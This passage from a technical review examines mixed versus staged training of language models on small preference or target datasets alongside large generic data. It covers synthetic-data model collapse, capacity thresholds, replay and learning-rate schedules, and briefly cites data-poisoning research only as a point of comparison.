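The conflict in the one-parameter example closely resembles one in research on synthetic data. "Model collapse" is the decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on the output of other models. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stronger version, in which even a small fixed share of synthetic data stops a model from improving beyond a certain point, however much data it gets.

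They studied linear regression on real and synthetic examples with different labelling rules. Let $p$ be the synthetic share, $d$ the number of parameters, $n$ the total number of examples, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise and $c^2$ the average squared disagreement between the two rules. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, and all inputs vary equally, the error on real data is approximately

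$$\sigma^2 \frac{d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If preference data corresponds to real data and generic data to synthetic data, then $p = 1 - r$. At $r = 0.005$ the persistent error is $0.995^2 c^2$, or 99% of the disagreement, as in the one-parameter example.

The paper's best-known claim, that 1% synthetic data can be enough for collapse, is true, but the effect is small. At $p = 0.01$ the persistent error is only $0.0001c^2$, and with $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$ it exceeds the ordinary error only beyond 10,000 examples per parameter. The problem is much more serious for a small preference set, because the conflicting source makes up nearly all of the mixture.

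Reweighting the sources reduces the persistent error, but Dohmatob and colleagues show that some remains at any fixed positive weight on the synthetic data. The error disappears only if that weight shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

### Stochastic gradient descent with many parameters

Dohmatob and colleagues analysed the best fit to a dataset, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, September 2026) extended the analysis to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where order can matter. Their version of SGD updates the parameters after each example and uses each example once.

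In their setting there are $M$ synthetic and $N$ real examples. The inputs $x$ come from the same distribution, and the labels follow different linear rules:

$$y = x^\top w_1^* + \xi_1 \ \text{(real)}, \qquad y = x^\top w_2^* + \xi_2 \ \text{(synthetic)}, \qquad \delta = w_2^* - w_1^*$$

The noise terms $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and $\delta$ is the mismatch between the two optima. Li and Zou measure its size as $\|\delta\|_H^2 = \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the average of $xx^\top$, which gives the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. They measure success only by the error on real data.

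For mixed training they proved upper and lower bounds. As the total grows with the synthetic share fixed at $p = M/(M+N)$, the excess error approaches a limit of order

$$p^2\,\|\delta\|_H^2$$

The excess error is how much the error exceeds that of the best linear rule for the real data. Averaging the parameters over the whole run, a common way to reduce noise in SGD, doesn't remove this limit.

The persistent error can be larger in larger models, because a small model can't capture the whole mismatch. Li and Zou represented model size as the number $D$ of random combinations of the inputs that the model can use. The persistent error is then proportional to $1 - D^{1-b}$, where $b > 1$ describes how quickly the mismatch fades across the less important directions. With $b = 1.5$, for example, this factor is 0.90 at $D = 100$ and 0.99 at $D = 10{,}000$.

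### What the second stage does

Two-stage training uses the $M$ synthetic examples first and the $N$ real ones second, with a fresh learning rate schedule for each stage. Li and Zou's Theorem 4.4 bounds the excess error, up to a constant factor, by

$$\underbrace{E_{\text{syn}}}_{\text{first-stage error}} + \underbrace{\Big\| \prod_{t=1}^{N} (I - \gamma_t H)\,\delta \Big\|_H^2}_{\text{mismatch that remains}} + \underbrace{\big(\alpha E_{\text{syn}} + \alpha \|\delta\|_H^2 + \sigma_1^2\big)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}}_{\text{noise}}$$

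Here $E_{\text{syn}}$ is the first stage's excess error on synthetic data, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ of the second stage, and $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the input distribution. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $N/\log N$. $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions in which the second stage can substantially move the parameters.

The middle term corresponds to $0.9^{25}$ in the one-parameter example. Each training step on real data shrinks the remaining mismatch, quickly in directions where the inputs vary a lot and slowly in the others. Unlike a mixed run, which keeps reintroducing the mismatch, a second stage on real data only reduces it.

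It follows (Corollary 4.5) that if both datasets grow with $p$ fixed, and $D_{\text{eff}}$ grows more slowly than $N_{\text{eff}}$, the excess error of two-stage training goes to zero. Continuing with the first stage's decayed learning rate makes the mismatch fade more slowly but doesn't change this result.

With $p$ fixed, though, the real dataset must grow without limit along with the synthetic one. If a developer has 5,000 preference examples and keeps adding generic data, $N$ stays fixed while $p$ approaches 1. The noise term depends only on the real data, so extra generic data can't reduce the part due to $\sigma_1^2$. For $N = 5{,}000$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 590 (using natural logarithms). Ignoring the unknown constant factor, $D_{\text{eff}}$ would have to be about 59 or less to reduce the label-noise part to a tenth of $\sigma_1^2$.

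### How large the mismatch has to be

Whether the first stage helps at all depends on the mismatch. It replaces the distance between the starting point and the real optimum with the distance between the two optima. Li and Zou worked this out exactly for one parameter. Let $w_0$ be the starting value and $w^*$ the real optimum. Synthetic pretraining then lowers the expected error, compared with training on the same real data alone, if and only if

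$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{M} < (w_0 - w^*)^2$$

Suppose the right-hand side and $\sigma_2^2$ are both 1. If $\delta^2 = 0.5$, three synthetic examples are enough. If $\delta^2 = 0.99$, it takes more than 100, and if $\delta^2$ is 1 or more, no number is enough. Training on real examples afterwards reduces both the benefit and the harm of the synthetic ones.

That condition compares staging with using no synthetic data. The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues gives a rough comparison of staging and mixing. With 5,000 preference examples, 995,000 generic ones, 50 parameters and noise variance 1 in both sets, training to convergence on the preference data gives an error of $50/5{,}000 = 0.01$. Pooling everything gives $0.00005 + 0.99c^2$. Mixing at the natural share therefore gives a lower error than staging only when $c^2$ is below about 0.01.

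Near that boundary, a compromise works better than either extreme. At $c^2 = 0.01$, weighting the two losses about equally halves the error, to 0.005. The developer could get a similar result by stopping the second stage early. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) also found, for several statistical models, that plentiful substitute data can reduce the error substantially, but only with well-chosen weights.

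The persistent error seems to come from keeping each dataset's share fixed, though Li and Zou attribute it to mixing itself. In *Mixed-Sample SGD*, Deng and Kpotufe (2025) designed a method that draws from both datasets throughout training but adjusts how often it uses each. It also trains a second model on the small target set alone. When the main model does worse than the second on target examples by more than a set margin, the method samples the target set more often. Deng and Kpotufe proved that, in linear regression, the final error is within a constant factor of the better of two guarantees, one for training on the target data alone and one for training on the larger source alone. Staging is therefore not the only way to avoid the persistent error.

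### From regression to language models

Li and Zou also ran small tests on neural networks. For image classification, they used a weak network to produce the synthetic labels. The loss under mixed training soon levelled off, while the loss under two-stage training kept falling and ended slightly lower. For text, they trained a 16-million-parameter language model on real Wikipedia articles and synthetic continuations, for up to 393 million tokens. Two-stage training came closer than mixed training to the results of training on real text alone.

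The quality of the synthetic text also mattered. In a separate test with up to 50 million real tokens in the second stage, pretraining on good synthetic text helped, but pretraining on text sampled almost at random did lasting harm. None of these tests used real data as scarce as a typical preference set, and none compared staging with a mixture at a well-chosen ratio.

The theory assumes a squared loss, labels that follow exactly linear rules and a single pass over the data. Language models don't meet these assumptions, and developers often fine-tune on a small set for several epochs. The theory also gives no weight to performance on the generic data. In the one-parameter example, generic loss rises to 86% of its value at $B$, which a developer who wants the model to keep its general abilities can't ignore.

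The assumption of identical inputs probably matters most. Under it, the input gives no information about which dataset an example came from, so a single set of parameters has to be a compromise between the two. In practice, prompts in a preference set often differ from generic text in topic or format, and a language model can learn to respond differently to each. To the extent that it does, the conflict disappears and mixing works about as well as staging.

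*The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2022) covers the opposite case, in which the inputs differ. Pretraining on plentiful data and then taking small fine-tuning steps on scarce target data can work well in this case if the inputs in the two datasets vary in similar directions. Most real pairs of datasets probably fall between these cases, with some shared prompts on which the answers conflict and many others on which they don't.

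## Biographies mixed into web text

The one-parameter model leaves out capacity, the amount a network can store. A real network may not have room for everything in the mixture, in which case the generic data can crowd out a small dataset even if the two don't conflict.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, give the clearest demonstration. They wrote short biographies of many invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They chose these details at random, so a model can't infer them and has to memorise each one. They mixed the biographies into ordinary text from FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value) or the Pile (a broad collection of web pages, books, code and papers). The models came from Pythia, an open family made for research, and ranged from 14 million to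 6.9 billion parameters.

To test memory, the team gave a model the start of a sentence about one of the people and checked whether it completed the sentence with exactly the right detail. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

### Almost nothing learned from a fifth of the data

For models with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies to learn, accuracy stayed near zero as the mixing ratio $r$ rose from 0.1 to 0.25, where it was 0.8%. It reached 7.3% at $r = 0.3$ and 58.1% at $r = 0.45$. Models with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies to learn scored near zero up to $r = 0.3$ and about 80% at $r = 0.4$.

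Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At $r = 0.2$, the 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, as did the 410-million-parameter model after about 200 times. This 20% share is much larger than the 0.5% that a small preference set might make up.

Model size also has a threshold. With $r$ held fixed, small models memorised very few biographies, but models above a critical size suddenly memorised most of them. When models train on biographies alone, the amount they memorise grows smoothly with size, so the abrupt change comes from mixing.

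Gu and colleagues also tried a small reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line through two points, $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$. Accuracy again changed abruptly with the mixing ratio. A model that has learned this procedure can apply it to new points, so the effect isn't limited to memorization.

### The knapsack account

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training a model to packing a knapsack with the most valuable contents that fit. Each unit of the model's limited capacity goes wherever it reduces the total loss most.

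Suppose the model has capacity $M$ and uses $m$ of it for web text. The loss on web text typically falls as a power of the capacity available, say $L_{\text{gen}} = E + A m^{-\alpha}$, where $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. In the mixture this loss has weight $1-r$, so one more unit of capacity for web text reduces the total loss by

$$(1-r)\,\alpha A\, m^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

This gain shrinks as $m$ grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. The gain never reaches zero, because there is always a rarer pattern left to learn.

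The biographies behave differently because every person appears equally often, so storing any one fact reduces the loss by the same amount. If $p$ is the frequency of one fact within the biography data, each unit of capacity used for biographies reduces the total loss by about $rp$, in suitable units, until the model has stored all the biographies.

A model that spends all its capacity on web text will therefore gain from storing its first biography only if $rp$ exceeds the value of the last unit it gave to web text. The two are equal when

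$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{\alpha A}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

When $r$ is small, this gives the paper's power law, in which the critical ratio is proportional to $1/(p\,M^{\alpha+1})$. Below that ratio, the model does best to use every unit for web text and store no biographies, even if they would easily fit. Longer training didn't help because extra steps only bring the model closer to this optimum.

The change can be sharp. In one example, $\alpha = 0.5$, the model has a capacity of 100 units, the biographies need 20, and the other constants are chosen so that the threshold is $r = 0.25$. The second threshold in the table, the ratio at which the model stores the whole set, is higher than the first because each unit taken from web text harms performance on that text more than the one before.

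| Model capacity | Biographies (units needed) | Stores none below $r$ = | Stores all above $r$ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 25% | 32% |
| 200 | 20 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 59% |
| 100 | 10 | 14% | 16% |

Doubling the number of biographies halves $p$ and raises the threshold. This is presumably why the 410-million-parameter models, which had four times as many people to learn, needed a mixing ratio at least as high as the smaller models.

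### Learning more from less data

Oddly, the last row of the table suggests that discarding part of the small dataset may help. Gu and colleagues tested this by training on a random subset of the biographies while keeping $r$ the same. Each remaining biography then appears more often, which raises $p$ and can lift the subset over the threshold.

In the numerical example, the model learns none of the biographies when $r = 0.2$ and the mixture includes all of them. If the developer keeps half, the threshold falls to 14% and the model learns all of that half. If the developer keeps 80%, the threshold is 21%, just above the actual 20%, and the model again learns nothing. In the experiments, accuracy similarly collapsed when the team kept 62.5% of the set. A developer who tries this needs to test several subset sizes, because keeping slightly too much can lose the whole benefit.

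The second remedy was to rewrite the biographies more compactly. Most tokens in a biography are connecting words that carry no facts. Shorter versions repeat each fact more often within the same number of tokens, which raises $p$ without removing anyone's biography.

Both remedies keep the single mixed run and leave the share of web text unchanged, so they reduce generic performance less than raising $r$ does. Staging would instead add a final stage on biographies alone, which sets $r$ to 1. On this account, the model would then store the biographies by giving up some of what it learned from web text. If training on web text resumed afterwards, the model would lose the biographies again.

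### How small models lose rare tasks

The knapsack account describes where a model should end up, but gradient descent doesn't explicitly solve a packing problem. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studied how the neglect arises during training.

They began with a network of adjustable width that learned 32 regression tasks at once, some far more common than others. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within that task. A narrow network therefore uses its width for minor features of common tasks before the main features of rare ones.

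In one test, the team repeatedly withheld a rare task for a set number of steps (1,280 in one run) and then showed it in a single enlarged batch, so its overall frequency didn't change. Narrow networks learned the task from each enlarged batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it.

This happens because the gradients from the common tasks become weak once a wide network has learned those tasks, so they stop overwriting anything else. A narrow network never finishes learning them, so their gradients stay strong. Similarly, predictable tokens produce almost no gradient once a model has learned them, but a model that is too small never learns all the common material. This helps to explain how easy tokens could drown out rare ones, as Shen and colleagues argue.

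Huang and colleagues then repeated the test in realistic pretraining. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two arbitrary symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition on such symbols. They varied how often the examples appeared, from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could solve examples they hadn't seen in training.

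Spacing also mattered, since adding one hundred examples every hundred batches gave a worse result than adding one example to every batch, although the total was the same. For a small model, a concentrated block of preference data in the middle of a run is probably a bad choice because the generic batches after it will erase much of its effect. A block at the end of the run avoids this problem because no generic batches follow it.

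Huang and colleagues also stress that the small networks in their regression experiments could represent all the tasks, and they cite earlier work in which post-training taught models tasks that pretraining had not. This evidence supports upweighting about as well as it supports a separate later stage for small models. The paper suggests that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

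### Why preference data is a different case

The biographies are close to a worst case, and the power law suggests that large models would have less trouble. If $\alpha$ is still 0.5 and a 70-million-parameter model starts to learn the 320,000 biographies at $r = 0.25$, a 7-billion-parameter model, with 100 times the capacity, would have a threshold about 1,000 times lower. It would start to learn the same biographies at a share of about 0.03%, if the law held that far. With 5,000 biographies instead of 320,000, each one would be 64 times as frequent within its set, and the threshold would fall to about 0.0005%. These figures depend on the assumed $\alpha$, but a 0.5% share is so far above them that limited capacity alone is unlikely to keep a large model from learning a small preference set.

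Preferences probably also use less of the model's capacity than separate facts, since five thousand examples of concise, polite answers may all teach the same few habits. In the knapsack account, each habit has a very high $p$.

This may be why research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in training data, suggests the opposite. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a roughly constant number of distinctive documents can change a model's behaviour however large the rest of the corpus is. So for a simple and distinctive pattern, the number of examples can matter much more than their share of the data.

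Some preference data does resemble the biographies. A company might write examples of hundreds of unrelated exceptions to its general policy, each appearing only once or twice. A small model could learn the general tone well but fail to learn the exceptions, and an average score over the whole set would hardly show that failure.

The threshold is also sharp partly because the experiment makes every biography equally common, so all of them become worth storing at nearly the same ratio. Gu and colleagues add a caveat about heterogeneous data, where some items are common and others rare.

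Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extended the idea of competition for capacity to ordinary mixtures of sources such as code, books and encyclopaedia articles. They assume that all sources share basic skills like grammar, and that each also has its own specialised skills, ranging from fairly common to very rare. If the model learns the $x_i$ most common skills of source $i$, the remaining loss on that source is $c_i x_i^{-b_i}$, where $c_i$ and $b_i$ are constants. The model divides its capacity to minimise the weighted total of these losses.

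Under this assumption, a small source generally loses capacity gradually as its share shrinks. If the other sources use nearly all the capacity and the small one still gets room for some specialised skills, the best $x_i$ is proportional to the small source's share raised to the power $1/(b_i+1)$. With $b_i = 0.5$, halving that share cuts the number of the source's skills that the model learns by 37% and raises the remaining loss on the source by about 26%. Dai and Zheng's full model, which also includes noise from limited data, predicted losses on real mixtures more accurately than earlier formulas. Fitting it only to smaller models was also enough to find good mixtures for larger ones. Competition for capacity therefore seems to occur in ordinary pretraining, but the usual result is probably a somewhat worse fit to the small source, starting with its rarest content.

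Unlike the models in these experiments, a model being fine-tuned has already learned the general patterns of language. The generic examples in a fine-tuning mixture mostly draw on skills it has, so less new common material competes with the preferences for capacity. Capacity could become tight again if the developer freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory, though none of these papers tests this directly.

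### Rare patterns in supervised fine-tuning

Two papers from 2026 report that SFT still neglects rare patterns. The first, *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026), infers this from a loss of variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six general-purpose models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers, then asked for several responses to the same prompt and measured how much the wording overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (identical text). For short stories from a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, overlap rose from 12.3 before SFT to 24.5 after. Quality, as judged by another model, rose from 3.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

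They propose two causes: the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets what it knew before. To test the first, they replaced the usual loss with focal loss, which multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target token and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect. Tokens the model already predicts well count for little. Overlap fell to 15.9, with quality almost unchanged at 4.7.

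This evidence is indirect, because focal loss also discourages confident predictions in general, which would make responses more varied even if the model had learned no more of the rare patterns. Another loss, GEM, which Klypa and Cherednichenko treat as a remedy for forgetting, reduced overlap further, to 13.2, and beat focal loss on short stories for all six models. Forgetting may therefore explain at least as much of the lost variety as neglect does. Klypa and Cherednichenko's own method combines the two losses and reduced overlap to 11.9, with a quality score of 4.6.

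Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, looked directly for training examples that models had failed to learn. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets until the loss stopped falling, then tested them on the same examples. To make free-form answers easy to score, they turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the original answer as the correct option. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of repeated attempts. On average, 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

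Insufficient training on rare or complex patterns is one of five causes they identify. Continuing training for as long as validation results improved raised accuracy on the affected tasks by only about two points, from 88.2% to 90.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Missing background knowledge looks like a bigger problem. Further pretraining on relevant text raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9 to 14 points, though the gains aren't strictly comparable because the tests were different. If a model fails to learn a careful example because it lacks the knowledge behind it, moving the example to the end of training is unlikely to help.

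Another of the five causes arises from training in sequence. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned models on several datasets one after another, the models became biased towards the most recent data and lost some of what they had learned from the earlier sets. Shuffling all the data together, and temporarily upweighting any subset whose accuracy dropped, raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. The effect was larger on the earliest material. On the first tenth of the summarisation data, a score for overlap with the reference summaries rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

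## Translation and replay: generic data kept in the second stage

Replay is the usual remedy for the forgetting that Xue and colleagues observed. Experiments on translation and on small language models suggest that it can also help a model learn the new material.

### French first, then French and Romanian

Some languages have far more translated text than others, so translation researchers faced the problem of a small dataset beside a large one early on. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, made a careful comparison of mixed and staged training. They had 40.9 million English–French sentence pairs and 610,000 English–Romanian pairs, so Romanian made up 1.5% of the data. They tried three schedules:

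- both languages throughout, with the Romanian share fixed at one of nine values from 10% to 90%
- French first, then Romanian alone
- French first, then a mixture of the two, with the same nine Romanian shares

The staged runs trained for 400,000 steps on French and then 50,000 steps in the second stage, in batches of 1,024 pairs. The fixed-mixture runs trained for the same total number of steps.

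Starting a new stage also restarts the learning rate schedule and resets the optimiser, and either change could help by itself. As a control, the team trained models on fixed mixtures for 400,000 steps, restarted the schedule and the optimiser, and then continued training on the same mixtures.

Training on French and then on a mixture gave a lower loss on Romanian than any fixed mixture, with or without the restart, and the model kept much of its ability in French. The result was similar when Romanian was replaced by Hindi (314,000 pairs), which is less closely related to French. It also held for models with twice as many layers.

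Training on French and then on Romanian alone gave worse results in both languages than training on French and then on a mixture of the two. French suffered from ordinary forgetting, while Romanian probably suffered from overfitting, because 50,000 steps on Romanian alone is about 84 passes over the Romanian set, compared with 42 when half of each batch is French. Choi and colleagues plotted the loss at the end of each run, so a shorter Romanian-only stage might have done better.

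When both datasets were large, staging didn't help. With French and Chinese (26 million pairs), performance on each language depended on how much of its own data the model saw. Training on French first didn't harm performance on Chinese, but it couldn't replace Chinese examples.

### Why the staged mixture did better

Choi and colleagues give two reasons. First, a model that already translates English into French starts learning Romanian from a better point than one with random parameters. Second, a model learns more from each Romanian example when Romanian makes up a larger share of the batch.

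Training with a large share of Romanian data can cause overfitting. The best fixed mixture for Romanian used a 40% share, which meant about 300 passes over the Romanian set in 450,000 steps. The best staged run used a 50% share, but its second stage was so short that the model made only 42 passes. The staged model did better on Romanian after seeing about a seventh as much Romanian data.

Romanian made up only 5.6% of the staged run overall, and the team didn't test a fixed mixture below 10%. A fixed 5.6% share would have given the model the same 42 passes, spread over the whole run. It probably wouldn't have done as well, since models trained on fixed mixtures with low Romanian shares learned the language slowly, and the best fixed mixture was 40% Romanian.

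In the one-parameter example, staging couldn't beat the best mixture on both losses, but that example left out overfitting. A fixed mixture has no good time to stop, because the model starts to overfit Romanian while it is still learning French. Staging lets the developer train on each language for as long as needed. This also fits the finding that staging didn't help with French and Chinese, where neither dataset was small enough to overfit.

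The staged model had a higher loss on its Romanian training examples than the models trained on fixed mixtures, but it did better on new examples. Staging therefore seems to discourage memorisation. The team tried to get the same effect with fixed mixtures by increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but this helped less.

All of this can happen without the French data overwhelming the Romanian, which had plenty of influence on the model at a 40% share. These experiments are good evidence for staging, but they don't support the argument from dilution.

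### Five languages and 13 billion parameters

The same team ran a larger test with a 13-billion-parameter model, which learned to fill in missing passages of web text in English, Hindi, Swahili, Gujarati and Gaelic. The data contained about 16,700 times as much English as Gaelic. Testing a grid of fixed mixtures would have taken too much compute, so they followed a common rule and sampled each language in proportion to its amount of data raised to the power $1/\tau$. They chose $\tau = 3.33$ after tests on smaller models. If the amounts are in characters, the rule raises Gaelic from 0.006% of the mixture to about 3.7%.

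Training on English first and then on all five languages gave the best result in four of them, with large gains for the three smallest and a slight gain for English. Restarting the learning rate also helped the fixed mixture, but less. Both schedules used the same language shares once all five were present, so the gain didn't depend on giving the small languages a larger share of the second stage.

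The best length for the first stage depends on which languages the developer wants to favor. In a test with a smaller model and 500,000 total steps, a longer English-only stage improved results for the three languages with the least data, even though it left fewer steps for training on them. Results for English and Hindi got worse. Hindi had too much data for the model to overfit, so the longer first stage only reduced its training time, and English had less time to recover after the learning rate restarted.

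### Replay against forgetting

Most research on replay measures how much old knowledge it saves. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, such as mathematics problems and emails. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. If a share $p$ of the fine-tuning mixture is pretraining data, their formula for the loss on pretraining data afterwards is

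$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. Replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model $1 + Bp$ times larger would. For mathematics problems $B$ is about 9,100, so 1% replay divides the middle term by about 28. For Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, $B$ is 287 and the same 1% only halves the term.

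Bethune and colleagues tried at most 5% replay, and it had little effect on the new task. It sometimes lowered the new task's loss when fine-tuning data was scarce, especially in small models, but the effect was small enough that they left it out of their formula for that loss.

### Replay as a help to the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tried keeping between 25% and 87.5% generic data in the second stage and found much larger benefits. They trained 150-million-parameter models on about 4 billion tokens in total. The target task was mathematics, code or instruction following, and each had only 4 million distinct tokens, or about 0.1% of the total without repetition. The rest was generic web text. They measured success only by the loss on new examples of the target data.

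Their baseline was ordinary fine-tuning, with web text first and target data second, and a separate cosine schedule for each stage. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data, and found that a model could train on that data 64 times before it overfitted. This tuning makes the baseline a fairer comparison than a second stage of arbitrary length. They then added web text to the second stage and shortened the first to keep the total number of steps the same.

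To express a difference in loss as an amount of data, they trained reference models on a uniform mixture with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$\hat L(D) = aD^{b} + c$$

Here $D$ is the number of target tokens and $b$ is negative. For any other schedule, they used the curve to find the $D$ that would give the reference method the same loss. The gain in "data efficiency" from schedule 1 to schedule 2 is the ratio of these two amounts:

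$$\frac{\hat D(L_2)}{\hat D(L_1)} = \left(\frac{L_2 - c}{L_1 - c}\right)^{1/b}$$

A gain of 2 means that schedule 1 would need about twice as much target data to match schedule 2. The corresponding drop in loss can be small. If $b$ were −0.2, a gain of 2 would mean that the part of the loss above $c$ fell by 13%.

Kotha and Liang also tested mid-training, in which the target data comes late in a single pretraining run, with one learning rate schedule and no optimiser reset. The table shows the gains over mid-training that puts all the target data at the end and uses no replay.

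| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training, with some target data moved earlier if that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

One caption in the paper gives the figures of 1.87 and 2.06 for mathematics, but the detailed results give both for instruction following.

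Moving some of the target data into the first stage more than doubled the gain for instruction following but did nothing for code. It also made replay less useful. In one test on code, replay no longer helped when three quarters of the target data was in the first stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) takes this further by repeating domain data throughout pretraining. A developer who can't change pretraining can still use replay, which achieved 46% of the best mid-training gain for instruction following and 67% for mathematics, measured on a logarithmic scale.

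### Why replay might help

Kotha and Liang tentatively offer two hypotheses for why replay helps. The loss jumps at the start of fine-tuning and takes some steps to recover. Replay may help by making the change of data less abrupt and by lengthening the stage, which leaves more time for the recovery.

Their other hypothesis is overfitting, which they illustrate with a linear regression with 400 parameters. The best parameters for the target task differ slightly from those found in pretraining. When there are fewer target examples than parameters, a model that fits the target data exactly also fits its noise, and can do worse than a random guess. Adding pretraining examples to the second stage greatly reduces this error.

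In the same regression, a well-tuned penalty on the size of the change from the pretrained parameters worked even better than replay without a penalty. Tuning weight decay in language models to look for a similar benefit yielded very little. But weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, while the regression penalty pulls them towards their pretrained values, so this result doesn't rule out a penalty like the one in the regression as an alternative to replay.

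### The learning rate can reverse the result

The learning rate schedule mattered much more than replay. For mathematics, lowering the learning rate only over the last 10% of the run, instead of over nearly all of it, raised data efficiency by a factor of about 28. The fitted curve covers only a 16-fold range of data, so this figure must rely partly on extrapolation. In early experiments with a cosine schedule, saving the target data for the end was worse than mixing it in uniformly.

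The settings of the mid-training experiments help to explain this. Each run had 1,024 steps, and one pass over the target data took one step. The team used 32 passes, so without replay, target data placed at the end filled the last 32 steps. The table shows the average learning rate at which the model would see a target example, assuming linear decay and ignoring the warm-up.

| Schedule | Steps that include target data | Average learning rate for target data (share of peak) |
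|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout, decay over the whole run | 1,024 | 50% |
| Target data last, decay over the whole run | 32 | 1.6% |
| Target data last, decay over the last 10% | 32 | 16% |
| Last stage 25% target data, decay over the last 10% | 128 | 60% |

With 75% replay, training on the target data begins before the learning rate falls, so some of the gain from replay in mid-training may come from a higher learning rate on that data. This can't be the whole explanation, because replay also helped in the fine-tuning experiments, where each stage had its own complete learning rate schedule.

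This fits the results of *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, in which mixing in web text helped when the learning rate fell throughout continued training but not when it stayed constant. In the 630-million-parameter model, the gain also disappeared if the learning rate started falling only when the mathematical text was introduced.

These results seem to conflict with the gains that Kotha and Liang found in fine-tuning, where the second stage also had its own learning-rate decay. The most likely reason is that the earlier experiments repeated their data, training on 4 million tokens dozens of times. The later experiments used at least 2.1 billion tokens of mathematical text, each at most once, so the model had little chance to overfit. If this is right, replay helps the target task mainly when the target set is small enough to need many passes, or when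 the learning rate would otherwise be too low by the time that set is introduced.

The learning rate also affects how many times data can be repeated before the model overfits. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied when the learning rate began to decay and found that an earlier decay caused overfitting after fewer passes, while a constant learning rate allowed the most. This may be because a model fits repeated examples more closely when its steps are small. If so, a long stage at a low learning rate could be a poor way to use a small dataset, since the model would learn fewer general patterns from it and memorise more of its details.

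Changing the data gradually isn't an easy solution. Choi and colleagues tried raising the small language's share steadily over a single run, but with a cosine schedule the learning rate was close to zero by the time the share was high. A slower decay solved that problem but made the overall result worse. *Index SLM Technical Report* suggests a similar explanation for its finding that late curated data didn't help under a cosine schedule: a model may need time to adapt to new data, and the learning rate at the end of the schedule is too low for it to do so.

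Several other adjustments might make better use of late data:

- *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests a finished model on the batches it saw during training. In its placement tests, high-quality data worked best at the point in the run where this loss was lowest, which could be well before the end.
- Zhu and colleagues reduce the batch size when better data arrives, which gives more updates from the same number of examples, and raise it again at the end to reduce noise. For a 15-billion-parameter model, this improved average accuracy by 1.7 points over a warmup-stable-decay schedule and by 3.0 over a cosine one.
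- Kotha and Liang recommend starting fine-tuning from a copy of the model saved before the learning rate fell, and ask developers to release such copies. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after SFT if pretraining had kept the learning rate constant.

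### Tests on 8-billion-parameter models

Replay also helped in more realistic fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a limited number of human demonstrations of web navigation. They didn't have the data from the model's earlier training, so they replayed public instruction data. Accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and replay improved it by up to 4.5%. Tuning weight decay without replay improved accuracy by less than 2%.

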